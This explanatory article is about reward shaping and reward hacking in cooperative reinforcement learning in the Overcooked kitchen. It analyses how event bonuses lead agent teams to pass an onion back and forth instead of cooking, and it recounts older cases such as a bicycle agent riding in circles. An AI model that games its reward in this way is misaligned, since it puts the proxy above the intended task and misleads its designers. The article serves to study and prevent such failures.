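# Event bonuses, potential-based shaping and reward hacking in cooperative reinforcement learning

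## What kinds of extra reward are being compared?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that has earned more reward. Cooperative reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, with a reward that depends on what they do together. Often the only reward the designer cares about comes at the end of a long joint task, and agents that start out acting almost at random almost never get that far. Designers therefore add extra rewards along the way, using event bonuses, potential-based shaping or influence shaping. A badly chosen extra reward can teach the team to collect it and neglect the task.

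### Agents, rewards and returns

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In a kitchen, it includes where everyone stands, what they are holding and what is in each pot. An action is something an agent can do in a single step. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives each action a probability in each state, and training adjusts those probabilities. An episode is one run through the task, from the start to the time limit.

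Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and not just the next reward. Most learning algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward of 20 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 7.3 to the return. A policy's value is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

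*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses the standard formal model for teams. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own local observation, the environment changes in response to their combined actions, and the whole team receives one shared reward. The task is partially observable if an agent's observation leaves out part of the state. For example, a cook who sees only the neighbouring squares cannot tell whether a pot across the room is full. In MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm for this setting, each agent acts on its own observations, but training uses a shared estimate of future return for all agents.

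A shared reward gives the agents a common interest but carries very little information about who did what. If one agent does the work during a long episode while the other stands still, both receive the same 20 points at the end.

### The soup kitchen

Most experiments on this subject use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, to study how well trained agents coordinate with people. Two cooks share a small grid. Each can move in four directions, wait or "interact", which picks up, puts down or uses whatever the cook is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, and an episode usually lasts 400 steps.

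The rules differ slightly between versions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the older version a pot starts cooking by itself once it holds three items, while the newer one needs an extra "interact". In the newer version, a cook can also start a pot before the recipe is complete.

The floor plan matters more. In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter cuts the kitchen in two. One cook can reach the onions and the dishes, the other can reach the pots and the serving area, and neither can make a soup alone. A single delivery takes seventeen interactions, or eighteen where somebody must start the pot. For each of the three onions, the first cook picks it up and sets it on the counter, and the second cook takes it and puts it in the pot, which makes twelve. The first cook also picks up a dish and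 sets it on the counter, and the second cook takes it, fills it and serves it, which makes five more. The work is split almost evenly between the two cooks, with a good deal of walking between interactions. Under the task reward alone, only the last interaction earns anything.

Even if each of the seventeen had a generous 50% chance of happening by luck in time for the next, a random team would deliver a soup only about once in 131,000 episodes. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained their MAPPO teams for 409,600 steps, or roughly a thousand episodes. With the delivery reward alone, the teams finished with an average score of 0.0 in Forced Coordination. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports the same problem with PPO, the algorithm on which MAPPO builds. PPO could not learn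 this layout within a million steps until the experimenters restored the intermediate rewards, which their software had been discarding.

The length of the chain seems to be enough to explain this. Hidden information is not a factor, because both cooks see the whole kitchen in the standard game, as Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) note in *OvercookedV2*, a new version they built partly to restrict that view. The need for teamwork does not explain all of it either, since Urgun and Gungor's teams also scored 0.0 in Asymmetric Advantages, a layout in which each cook can reach ingredients, dishes and a serving counter and could make soup alone. In a foraging game with episodes of only 50 steps, where two agents have to pick up food together, the same learner reached 0.704 out of a possible 1 on the task reward alone. The training runs are short, so they show only that a sparse reward (one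 that agents rarely receive) is a very slow way to begin in the kitchen, not that it can never work there.

### The standard bonuses

Carroll and colleagues rewarded their agents for intermediate steps and reduced these rewards to zero over the course of training. It has since become standard to give 3 points for placing an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. According to Yu and colleagues, a dish pickup is useful when no dish is lying on a counter and the cooks are carrying fewer dishes than there are soups, ready or unready.

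The same numbers appear in *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of kitchens, and in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). They are a convention rather than part of the game. Sheng and Paleja, for example, keep the 3 for an onion and the 5 for a soup but give no reward for a dish.

A single soup earns 17 points in bonuses (3 for each of the three onions, 3 for the dish and 5 for the pickup) and 20 points for delivery. A team that does everything except deliver the soup therefore collects nearly half of the available points.

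Extra rewards can also differ in credit allocation, meaning which cook gets the points. The game's built-in scheme gives each bonus to the cook who performs the event. In Forced Coordination, the cook who supplies the onions therefore gets nothing when the other cook puts one in the pot, unless the designer chooses to share the bonus.

### Three ways to pay for one onion

In Forced Coordination, the supplier can hand off an onion by setting it on the dividing counter for the other cook to pick up a few steps later. Each kind of extra reward treats this handoff differently.

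An event bonus is a fixed extra reward for every occurrence of a predefined event. If the designer gives 1 point for each handoff, the agents earn a point for passing an onion and another for passing it back. The bonus does not depend on what happens to the onion afterwards. When the event can happen often, the bonus is dense. The standard rewards of 3, 3 and 5 points are all event bonuses.

Potential-based shaping pays for changes in how promising the state is. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

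$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential is the number of onions that have reached the dividing counter or the far side of it, with $\gamma = 0.99$. When the supplier sets down the first onion, the potential rises from 0 to 1 and the team earns 0.99. If the supplier takes the onion back on the next step, the potential falls to 0 and the team loses 1 point, which is worth 0.99 after one step of discounting and exactly cancels the gain. Moving an onion back and forth therefore earns nothing. Extra rewards of this form provably leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

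Influence shaping rewards an agent for actions that raise the predicted chance of a teammate's follow-up action. In Sheng and Paleja's version, the follow-up is whichever action should change the kitchen most, and the teammate must take it within four steps. The reward is the increase in the predicted chance when the prediction takes the agent's action into account. If the supplier puts the onion within reach of an idle cook and the predicted chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the supplier receives 0.3 times a weight that the designer sets. If the cook had been just as likely to act anyway, the supplier would have received nothing for the same placement.

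Potential-based shaping and influence shaping are easy to confuse because both give an extra reward equal to the difference between two numbers. Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential of one state from the discounted potential of the next state. Influence shaping subtracts one prediction about a teammate from another prediction about the same teammate at the same moment. Sheng and Paleja use $\Phi$, the usual symbol for a potential, for a list of features such as the positions of cooks and objects. Because influence shaping uses no potential, the policy-invariance theorem does not apply to it, and only experiments can show whether it leads a team towards the task. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that raw influence "need not be task-beneficial".

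Designers can also combine these methods. Sheng and Paleja's agents received influence rewards on top of event bonuses for onions and soups.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward used in training while doing badly on the intended task. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups and never follows the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average return that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

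$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

That is, $\pi'$ is better than $\pi$ by the first measure and worse by the second. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, but the owner would rather have the other two rooms cleaned.

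In the kitchen, for example, a bonus of 1 point per handoff could be added to the 20-point reward for delivering a soup. A pair of cooks that delivers one soup, which takes four handoffs (three onions and a dish), would score 24 in training. A pair that passes one onion back and forth fifty times would score 50, more than twice as much, without earning any task reward.

This standard is hard to meet because two reward functions count as hackable if such a pair of policies exists, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same value. So practically any event bonus worth adding makes a hackable pair with the task reward, including bonuses that work well.

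*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what a designer would want to know. It assumes a training reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic problem. The training reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions.

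In experiments with teams, the training reward therefore cannot serve as the measure of success. Urgun and Gungor judge every team by its task return, the undiscounted points it earns from deliveries, regardless of any extra reward it received in training.

### Seeds

The same reward can also produce different teams. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting values of the neural network and the actions the agents try first. Researchers repeat each experiment, changing only the seed, and report the average and spread of the results to show how much is due to luck. Carroll and colleagues used five seeds, and Sheng and Paleja used twelve when they tested influence shaping on its own. With the standard bonuses shared equally between the cooks, Urgun and Gungor's teams averaged 194.8 points in Asymmetric Advantages over five seeds, with a standard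 deviation of 113.0. The best and worst of those five runs must therefore have been more than 200 points apart, a difference of more than ten soups an episode.

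## Why does paying for an event teach agents to repeat it?

An event bonus adds the same amount to the return every time the event happens. Suppose the designer pays $b$ points per event, and the team makes the event happen $N$ times in an episode. Leaving discounting aside for now, the team earns

$$\text{training return} = \text{task return} + bN.$$

A team can raise this total by doing more of the task or by increasing $N$. The fortieth handoff of the same onion adds as much to the total as the first handoff of an onion that ends up in a soup.

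Designers add the bonus because they expect $N$ and the task return to rise together. This is reasonable early in training, since two cooks separated by a counter will never deliver anything until they learn to pass things across it. The bonus becomes a problem when the agents can raise $N$ without making soup. In one of their experiments, Sheng and Paleja rewarded teams for handoffs, counting one whenever an agent dropped an item and another picked it up within a short time. A handoff counted regardless of what the item was, where it went next or how often it had already crossed the counter.

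### How large a bonus is too large?

In a kitchen where the onions have to cross a counter but the dishes do not, each soup needs three handoffs (Forced Coordination needs four). An episode lasts 400 steps, a soup takes 40 steps and a delivery earns 20 points. A team that cooks for the whole episode delivers ten soups and makes 30 handoffs, so with a bonus of $b$ per handoff its training return is $200 + 30b$.

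Now let the two cooks pass a single onion back and forth across the counter instead. If they manage a handoff every four steps, they make 100 in an episode and earn $100b$. They deliver nothing. This loop earns more than cooking when

$$100b > 200 + 30b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b > \frac{200}{70} \approx 2.86.$$

| Bonus per handoff | Training return from cooking | Training return from the loop |
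|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 215 | 50 |
| 1 | 230 | 100 |
| 2 | 260 | 200 |
| 3 | 290 | 300 |
| 5 | 350 | 500 |

The task return is 200 for cooking and 0 for the loop in every row. At a bonus of 3, the loop, which produces no soup, scores only 10 points more than cooking in training.

The threshold is easier to understand over the time it takes to make one soup. In those 40 steps the looping pair makes ten handoffs and the cooking pair makes three, so seven extra handoffs have to make up for 20 points. In general, if a soup takes $L$ steps, earns $R$ points and needs $k$ handoffs, and the loop produces a handoff every $m$ steps, the threshold is

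$$b^* = \frac{R}{L/m - k}.$$

The length of the episode has dropped out. Doubling it doubles both returns and leaves the threshold where it was.

The threshold depends heavily on how quickly the agents can loop and cook. If the cooks need only one step to put the onion down and one to pick it up, $m$ falls to 2 and the threshold falls to about 1.18. The threshold is also about 1.18 if the loop still takes four steps but the team needs 80 steps to make a soup. Discounting lowers the threshold too, because the loop yields bonuses from the start, while the first delivery comes 40 steps in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and handoffs 10, 20 and 30 steps into each soup, the threshold is about 2.4. Other bonuses can raise the threshold if agents can collect them only by cooking. The standard set, worth 17 points per soup, would raise it to 37/7, or about 5.3.

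The bonus size at which the loop becomes better than cooking also depends on which cook receives the bonus. Suppose a handoff bonus went only to the cook who picks the item up, as with the game's built-in bonuses, while both cooks counted the full 20 for each delivery. In the loop, each cook would collect 50 bonuses. The cook who supplies the onions collects none while cooking, so the loop is better for that cook once $50b > 200$, or when the bonus exceeds 4. The other cook already collects 30 bonuses while cooking, so the loop is better for that cook only when the bonus exceeds 10. Between 4 and 10, the onion supplier would do better in the loop and the other cook would do better cooking, although both receive the same reward for soup.

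Bonuses of this size are common. The standard ones are 3 and 5 points, and *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), which trains agents under many reward schemes for another version of Overcooked, lets the weight of each extra reward range from 0 to 10. None of these bonuses is for handoffs, so the 2.86 threshold does not apply to them. A designer has to work out a separate threshold for each event from how fast the agents could repeat it.

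A team can also mix cooking and looping. A needless handoff takes four steps, in which the team could have made a tenth of a soup, worth $(20 + 3b)/10$ points, and it earns $b$. That trade becomes worthwhile at the same bonus of 2.86, so in this example a team gains nothing by splitting its working time between the two. But cooks who have nothing to do until a pot is ready can pass an onion back and forth without delaying a soup, and any positive bonus makes this worth doing. This does no harm as long as the soups still arrive on time.

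### A wrong reward or an unfinished search

Above the threshold, the loop scores higher than cooking on the measure used in training, so a team that settles into it has learned what it was rewarded for. The designer has to change the reward, because more training will not help and a stronger algorithm should only reach the loop more reliably.

Below the threshold, cooking still earns more, but a team may end up in the loop anyway because the loop is much easier to find. A handoff takes two interactions, while a delivery in Forced Coordination takes seventeen, and two agents exploring near a counter will soon make a handoff by accident. They therefore receive the handoff bonus early in training, before they have any experience of the reward for soup. At that stage, they can learn that passing things earns more than wandering around. A skilled team would earn 230 points where they earn 100,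 but that difference doesn't affect what they learn until they start to deliver soup.

Some more arithmetic shows how strong this pull is. Suppose a looping team spends 40 steps trying to make a soup and succeeds with probability $p$. It gives up ten handoffs, worth $10b$. Even if the attempt fails, say that it includes the usual three handoffs, worth $3b$. The attempt pays on average only if

$$20p + 3b > 10b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > 0.35\,b.$$

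With a bonus of 2, trying to cook is worthwhile only if the team succeeds at least 70% of the time. The required success rate is 35% with a bonus of 1 and 3.5% with a bonus of 0.1. It reaches 100% at a bonus of 2.86, the threshold given earlier. A bonus just under that threshold is therefore unsafe, because cooking remains the best behaviour only for a team that already cooks almost perfectly.

This is an argument for small bonuses, but it does not show that the best bonus is zero. Practice at passing also raises $p$, since a team has to be able to pass onions before it can make soup, and without a bonus the agents may never get that far. Whether a team moves on from passing to cooking depends partly on what it happens to try, which is one reason runs that differ only in seed can end so differently.

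The two failures look identical on screen, with two cooks moving one onion back and forth. To tell them apart, a designer can write a simple cooking routine by hand and score it with the training reward. If the routine scores lower than the trained team, the problem is the reward. If it scores higher, the team has failed to learn a higher-scoring behavior, and different training might help.

### Which events can agents farm?

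Agents farm an event when they make it happen repeatedly to collect the bonus. Handoffs are close to ideal for this. Two handoffs earn the team $2b$ points and leave the onion with the cook who started with it and both cooks in their original positions, so they can repeat the exchange.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the general rule for the case without discounting. To avoid this kind of trouble, the extra rewards along any sequence of steps that returns to its starting state must add up to zero. The bonuses for the two handoffs add up to $2b$, so the handoff bonus breaks the rule. Potential-based shaping satisfies it because a state's potential is the same each time the agents return there.

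A cook cannot, however, take an onion back out of a pot and put it in again under the rules these sources describe. *ToM2Vec* (2026), which has language models play the game, gives its players a full list of instructions. They can put an ingredient into a pot, which holds at most three, and they empty it by collecting the finished soup with a dish. In the documentation of cogrid, a software library with its own version of the kitchen, taking anything out of a pot also requires a plate. In *MEAL*, a cook can plate the soup only after it has finished cooking.

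The bonus for filling a pot therefore soon runs out. In a kitchen with two empty pots, a team that only adds onions can collect the bonus six times. At 3 points each, that totals 18 points, less than the 20 for a single delivery. To earn a seventh bonus, the team has to let a soup cook, fetch a dish and empty the pot. By then it has done nearly everything a delivery requires and only has to carry the soup a few squares further to earn the 20 points. The team could leave the soup on a counter instead, but it would give up the largest reward in the game to save a short walk. In cogrid, a counter square also holds only one object.

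The time a needless handoff takes matters as much as reversibility. If the counter were placed so that each needless handoff took ten steps, the loop would produce four handoffs in the time of one soup, while cooking would produce three, and the threshold would rise to 20. Once a needless handoff takes more than 40/3 steps, or about 13, the loop produces fewer handoffs than cooking does, so no bonus, however large, makes the loop the better choice.

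Some rewards, at the other extreme, need no action. Some of the extra rewards in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* are for being close to a pot, the dish dispenser or a soup. If the game gives such a reward at every step, a cook can keep collecting it by standing still.

Even an event that is hard to repeat can happen without progress. Gessler and colleagues point out that in a kitchen with several recipes, a cook can earn the usual bonus by adding an ingredient that does not belong in the current order. Being unable to take the ingredient back out makes matters worse here, because the pot now holds the start of a wrong soup. In the experiments of Urgun and Gungor, teams learned to exploit the 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, which the game awarded even for soups that nobody could deliver. Both bonuses reward a step that usually leads to a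 delivery, but agents can also earn them when it does not.

Conditions on the bonus can close some of these loopholes. For example, the standard dish bonus rewards only useful pickups. Without that condition, a cook acting alone could collect the bonus repeatedly by putting a dish down and picking it up again.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

Researchers met this problem well before they trained teams of simulated cooks. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. To help it get there, they first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.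 "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote, in a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes at length in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Later accounts have changed some of the details. In a lecture, Parr describes the extra reward as one for balancing, which could add up until it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. That could happen, but Randløv and Alstrøm attribute the behavior to rewarding the agent for heading toward the goal without penalizing it for heading away.

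Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with simple arithmetic. An agent moves along a short row of states towards a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point with every step. A designer who wants it to hurry adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back leaves the agent 1 point ahead. With no discounting and no time limit, it can collect more than the goal is worth by going back and forth for long enough.

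Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, recreated the bicycle problem in a simple experiment. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and earns a reward only on reaching the bottom right corner. An episode ends there or after 10,000 steps. The experimenters added a bonus of 1 point for every move right or down, since those moves lead to the goal. An agent that takes the direct route collects the bonus about 40 times, while one that alternates between right and left for the whole episode collects it 5,000 times.

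Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse at the task as training went on, because it learned to collect the bonus by repeating a cycle. If it had only been slow to find the goal, more training should have helped, or at least done no harm.

The same researchers also found a case in which a cycle did much less harm. In the cart-pole problem, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it for as long as possible. The researchers gave the agent a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This bonus also breaks Parr's rule, but the agent did not do as badly as in the grid, since the task more or less requires going round a cycle for as long as possible. The bonus still changed which behaviour was best, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would do the task flawlessly but never earn the bonus.

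The soccer case is just as famous but much less well documented. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list on a discussion forum, attributes it to David Andre and Astro Teller, who told the computer scientist Stuart Russell about it. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded a player for touching the ball. The player learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as it could. The story has no published experiment, number of runs or learning curve to support it, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs.

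*Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller's paper on a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, describes scoring rules that would have stopped the vibrating player, though it does not mention that problem. Andre and Teller bred their players by selecting and recombining programs, which is not reinforcement learning, but they too needed to reward good play before anyone could score a goal. A kick improved a player's score only if the player then saw the ball roll out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot was useless. They also capped the total credit for kicking and ordered the scores so that each kind of success outweighed all the lesser kinds combined, with winning the game at the top. The cap is essential to this ordering because, without it, a hundred and one touches worth a hundredth of a goal each would be worth more than a goal.

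Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, then explained the failure in general terms, tracing some well-known "bugs" of this kind to extra rewards that are not differences in potential. The bicycle agent earned points for approaching the goal and did not lose them when it turned away. If the points had come from a potential that rose towards the goal, it would have lost them as it moved away.

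## What happened when teams were paid for handoffs?

Sheng and Paleja rewarded handoffs directly to test whether a simple bonus could replace influence shaping. They called this condition a "reward-hacking" baseline. In both kitchens they tested, teams with the handoff bonus scored far below teams without it.

### Why passing looked worth paying for

One of the two kitchens, Pipeline, requires cooks to complete a longer chain of joint steps than usual before an onion reaches a pot. Sheng and Paleja wrote a simple strategy for it by hand, in which each cook takes one role and items move from cook to cook. Standard learning algorithms scored much lower. With three cooks, MAPPO averaged 105.1 points, 68% less than the hand-written strategy, and HAPPO, a closely related algorithm, averaged 121.3 points, 63% less. These figures imply that the hand-written strategy scored about 328 points.

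Passing onions is not inherently faster than carrying them. Suppose the pot is 12 squares from the onions. Three cooks who each carry an onion the whole way and walk back deliver three onions every 24 steps. If they form a relay, with each cook covering four squares, they deliver one onion every eight steps, which is the same rate. The relay is faster when cooks can pass onions across a counter they would otherwise have to walk around, or when they would otherwise block each other. Blocking wastes time in this game because, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains, two cooks who try to enter the same square at once both stay where they are.

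Learners have trouble finding the relay because the first cook gets no reward for putting an onion down. The standard bonuses start when an onion goes into a pot, and in Pipeline that happens only after the cooks have successfully passed it along. In *Influence-Salient Coordination Shaping for Scalable Cooperative MARL*, a workshop paper on an earlier version of their method, Sheng and Paleja (2026) point out that an object on a counter may become valuable only if another agent later picks it up. They also found that influence shaping increased both scores and the number of handoffs across counters. A designer who saw this could reasonably decide to give a bonus for handoffs.

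However, a team does not always need a handoff bonus to learn to pass. In two-cook Forced Coordination, where every onion and dish has to cross the counter, Sheng and Paleja's plain MAPPO teams averaged 280.8 points an episode. That score takes roughly eight soups and more than 30 handoffs, and the teams reached it without any reward for the handoffs themselves. The 3 points for putting an onion in the pot came soon enough after the handoff for the teams to learn both steps.

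### The scores

Every team in the handoff experiment had three cooks, learned with MAPPO, and received Sheng and Paleja's usual bonuses for onions and soups. One group received only these bonuses, a second also received influence rewards, and a third also received the handoff bonus. Sheng and Paleja trained each group with 12 seeds in Pipeline and in Asymmetric Advantages, where cooks depend less on one another. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation across seeds.

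| Kitchen | MAPPO with influence shaping | MAPPO alone | MAPPO with handoff bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 155.5 ± 48.4 | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 195.6 ± 23.5 | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 |

Sheng and Paleja conclude that rewarding handoffs "does not reliably improve task performance", but that understates the harm in two kitchens. Compared with MAPPO alone, the bonus cut the average score by 54% in Pipeline and by 39% in Asymmetric Advantages. Chance differences between seeds are a poor explanation for drops this large. With 12 runs in each group, the gap was 57.1 points in Pipeline, about four times its standard error (how far chance alone typically moves such a gap), and 69.0 points in Asymmetric Advantages, nearly three times its standard error. The standard deviation also roughly tripled in both kitchens.

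The bonus made these teams worse and much less consistent, whatever the cooks were doing. That result is fairly solid, but most of the conclusions one might draw from it are less so.

### What a point stands for

A score of 105 probably includes bonuses for onions and soups, rather than representing five deliveries at 20 points each. Sheng and Paleja do not say what the scores in this comparison include, but their other results suggest that the bonuses are counted. A complete soup earns 34 points under their rules: 9 for the three onions, 5 for the pickup and 20 for the delivery. In a small two-cook kitchen called Cramped Room, the best runs of five of the six training methods scored exactly 315. That equals nine complete soups plus three more onions in a pot, whereas deliveries alone would give a multiple of 20. In the two-cook version of Asymmetric Advantages, all 12 runs of one method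 scored 596, which equals seventeen complete soups plus six onions.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits their tests with human players, where they define the score as the total environment reward. Paleja also co-wrote *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), which lists bonuses of 3, 3 and 5 points as part of its "reward score". Other researchers keep such points out of their results. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for groups of agents, includes a version of the kitchen with an optional extra reward for training, and its instructions are to always set that reward to zero at test time.

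If the inference is right, each delivered soup earns a team at least 34 points, including 14 collected before delivery, so dividing a score by 34 gives the most soups the team can have delivered. In Pipeline, teams with the handoff bonus delivered at most 1.4 soups an episode on average, compared with limits of 3.1 for MAPPO alone, 4.6 with influence shaping and nine for the hand-written strategy. The true numbers are somewhat lower because teams also earn points for onions that never become soup, but a few such onions could hardly explain the 57-point gap between the handoff-bonus teams and MAPPO alone.

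It is also unclear whether the third group's scores include the handoff bonus. If they do, those teams made even less soup than their scores suggest, and the bonus looks worse.

### Did the cooks really pass things back and forth?

Sheng and Paleja say the average is low because agents in some runs can get stuck exchanging items for the immediate reward without making progress on the task, while other runs "largely ignore the added bonus". They cite the high variance as evidence, but publish no handoff counts or individual seed scores for these teams. They do list the best run for each of the other two groups.

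The variance does fit their account, and some teams evidently learned to cook despite the bonus. Scores can't be negative, so with a mean of 48.0 and a standard deviation of 47.7, at least one of the 12 Pipeline runs must have scored above 90, not far below the average for MAPPO alone.

Other explanations also fit. A team could cook steadily but add needless handoffs between useful steps, losing time without getting stuck in a loop. Or the additional points could have made it harder for the algorithm to estimate what an onion in the pot was worth, so that some teams learned more slowly. Counting the handoffs per delivered soup would help to separate these cases. If a team delivered no soup, a hundred handoffs would suggest a loop, while ten would suggest slow learning. Sheng and Paleja had already measured handoffs for their workshop paper, but unfortunately they do not report the same count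 here.

Endless exchange is still the most likely explanation for the scores of the worst runs, since handoffs are so easy to learn and repeat. But the published results do not document it directly.

### The missing number

The appendix does not give the size of the handoff bonus. This is the most important gap, because without the size we cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the teams failed to find a better strategy.

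Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Assume, as in the earlier example, three handoffs per soup and 100 handoffs in an episode of looping. A team as good as the average MAPPO team earns about 105 points without the bonus and makes about nine handoffs along the way. With a bonus of $b$ per handoff, the loop earns more than this team when

$$100b > 105 + 9b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b > 1.15.$$

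The hand-written strategy earns about 328 points and makes about 27 handoffs, so the loop overtakes it only when $b$ exceeds about 4.5. (If a soup in Pipeline needs more than three handoffs, both thresholds rise.)

With a bonus of 5, passing one onion back and forth would earn more than the best reported strategy for this kitchen, so the low scores would be unsurprising. With a bonus of 2, the loop would earn more than MAPPO teams usually do but much less than a skilled team could. With a bonus of 0.1, a full episode of looping would earn 10 points, less than a third of what one soup is worth. If a bonus that small had halved the scores, designers would have reason to worry about almost any reward for a repeatable event.

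Sheng and Paleja describe the stuck runs as "poor local optima". A local optimum is behaviour that every small change makes worse, although a quite different behaviour would be better. On the assumptions above, the description is correct only for bonuses below about 4.5. With a larger bonus, a team that left the loop for any other known behaviour would lose training reward.

Sheng and Paleja also do not mention reducing the bonus during training, although designers often do this with extra rewards. Gessler and colleagues, for example, set theirs to run out after 5 million of 10 million training steps. The cooks might have done better than with MAPPO alone if the handoff bonus had taught them to pass and then disappeared. The experiment also did not include Forced Coordination, where passing is unavoidable.

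### What the other two groups can tell us

The table is evidence against one badly chosen event bonus, the one for handoffs, rather than against event bonuses in general. The teams trained with MAPPO alone also collected two event bonuses, for onions and for soups, and they did better than the teams that collected three. No team in this experiment trained on deliveries alone. The baseline agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* did, and their cooking scores were very low. The handoff result doesn't show that the other two bonuses are safe, though, and Urgun and Gungor found teams exploiting the 5 points for a soup.

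Teams with influence shaping beat those with the handoff bonus by 107.5 points in Pipeline and 87.9 in Asymmetric Advantages, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Sheng and Paleja attribute the gap to the handoff bonus rewarding only one predefined event, whereas influence shaping can also reward a cook for setting up other useful responses, such as putting an ingredient in a pot.

That may be right, but the two rewards probably also differed greatly in size. Sheng and Paleja deliberately kept the influence reward to a few thousandths of a point per step, or one or two points over an episode of 400 steps. Even a handoff bonus of 0.5 would give a looping pair 50 points in the same time. The handoff bonus might have been harmless if it were much smaller, and a much larger influence reward might have done a lot of harm. An experimenter would have to test both rewards at several sizes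 to separate the effect of the kind of reward from the effect of its size.

The tuning was also uneven. Sheng and Paleja compared three time limits for the teammate's response in the same two three-cook kitchens before choosing four steps, but they report no similar search for the handoff bonus. Even with this tuning, influence shaping beat MAPPO alone in Asymmetric Advantages by only 18.9 points. That is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance.

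None of the groups used potential-based shaping, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against it.

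## Why do some training runs fail and others succeed?

Sheng and Paleja trained 12 teams with a handoff bonus in Pipeline. The teams differed only in their random seeds, yet their scores varied widely. Chance can make such teams differ early in training, and what they learn next can widen the gap.

This could happen in the example kitchen with a bonus of 1 point per handoff. Skilled cooking earns 230 points there in training and the loop earns only 100, so a team that ends up in the loop has missed a much better score.

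### From the first handoff to a habit

The cooks make their first handoffs by accident, long before their first delivery. The algorithm makes an action more likely when the reward that follows it is higher than predicted. At this stage only handoffs earn any reward, so the cooks put onions on the counter and pick them up more often. This leads to more handoffs, and so to more reward for the same actions.

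As these actions become more common, others become rarer. Suppose a cook has to choose five unusual actions in a row to break out of the loop and carry an onion to the pot. A cook who chooses an unusual action 30% of the time succeeds about once in 400 tries, while one who does so 10% of the time succeeds once in 100,000. Many algorithms slow this narrowing by adding a small reward for keeping the choice of actions varied.

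Each cook is also adapting to a partner who is changing in the same way. If one cook always hands the onion back, the other learns to wait at the counter for it. This makes handing the onion back a reliable way to earn a point, so the two habits strengthen each other.

The first few deliveries matter a great deal. Suppose every team makes 50 serious attempts at a soup before its behavior settles, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. About 36% of the teams will deliver no soup in that time, even though all the teams are equally skilled. The others will have at least one 20-point reward to learn from.

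### The dip between passing and cooking

One or two deliveries may not be enough for a training run to succeed, because with a bonus of 1, attempting a soup is worthwhile only if the attempt succeeds more than 35% of the time. In an episode of ten attempts, each with success rate $p$, a team earns $30 + 200p$ points in training, 30 of them from handoffs.

| Success rate per attempt | Training return from trying to cook | Training return from the loop |
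|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 100 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 70 | 100 |
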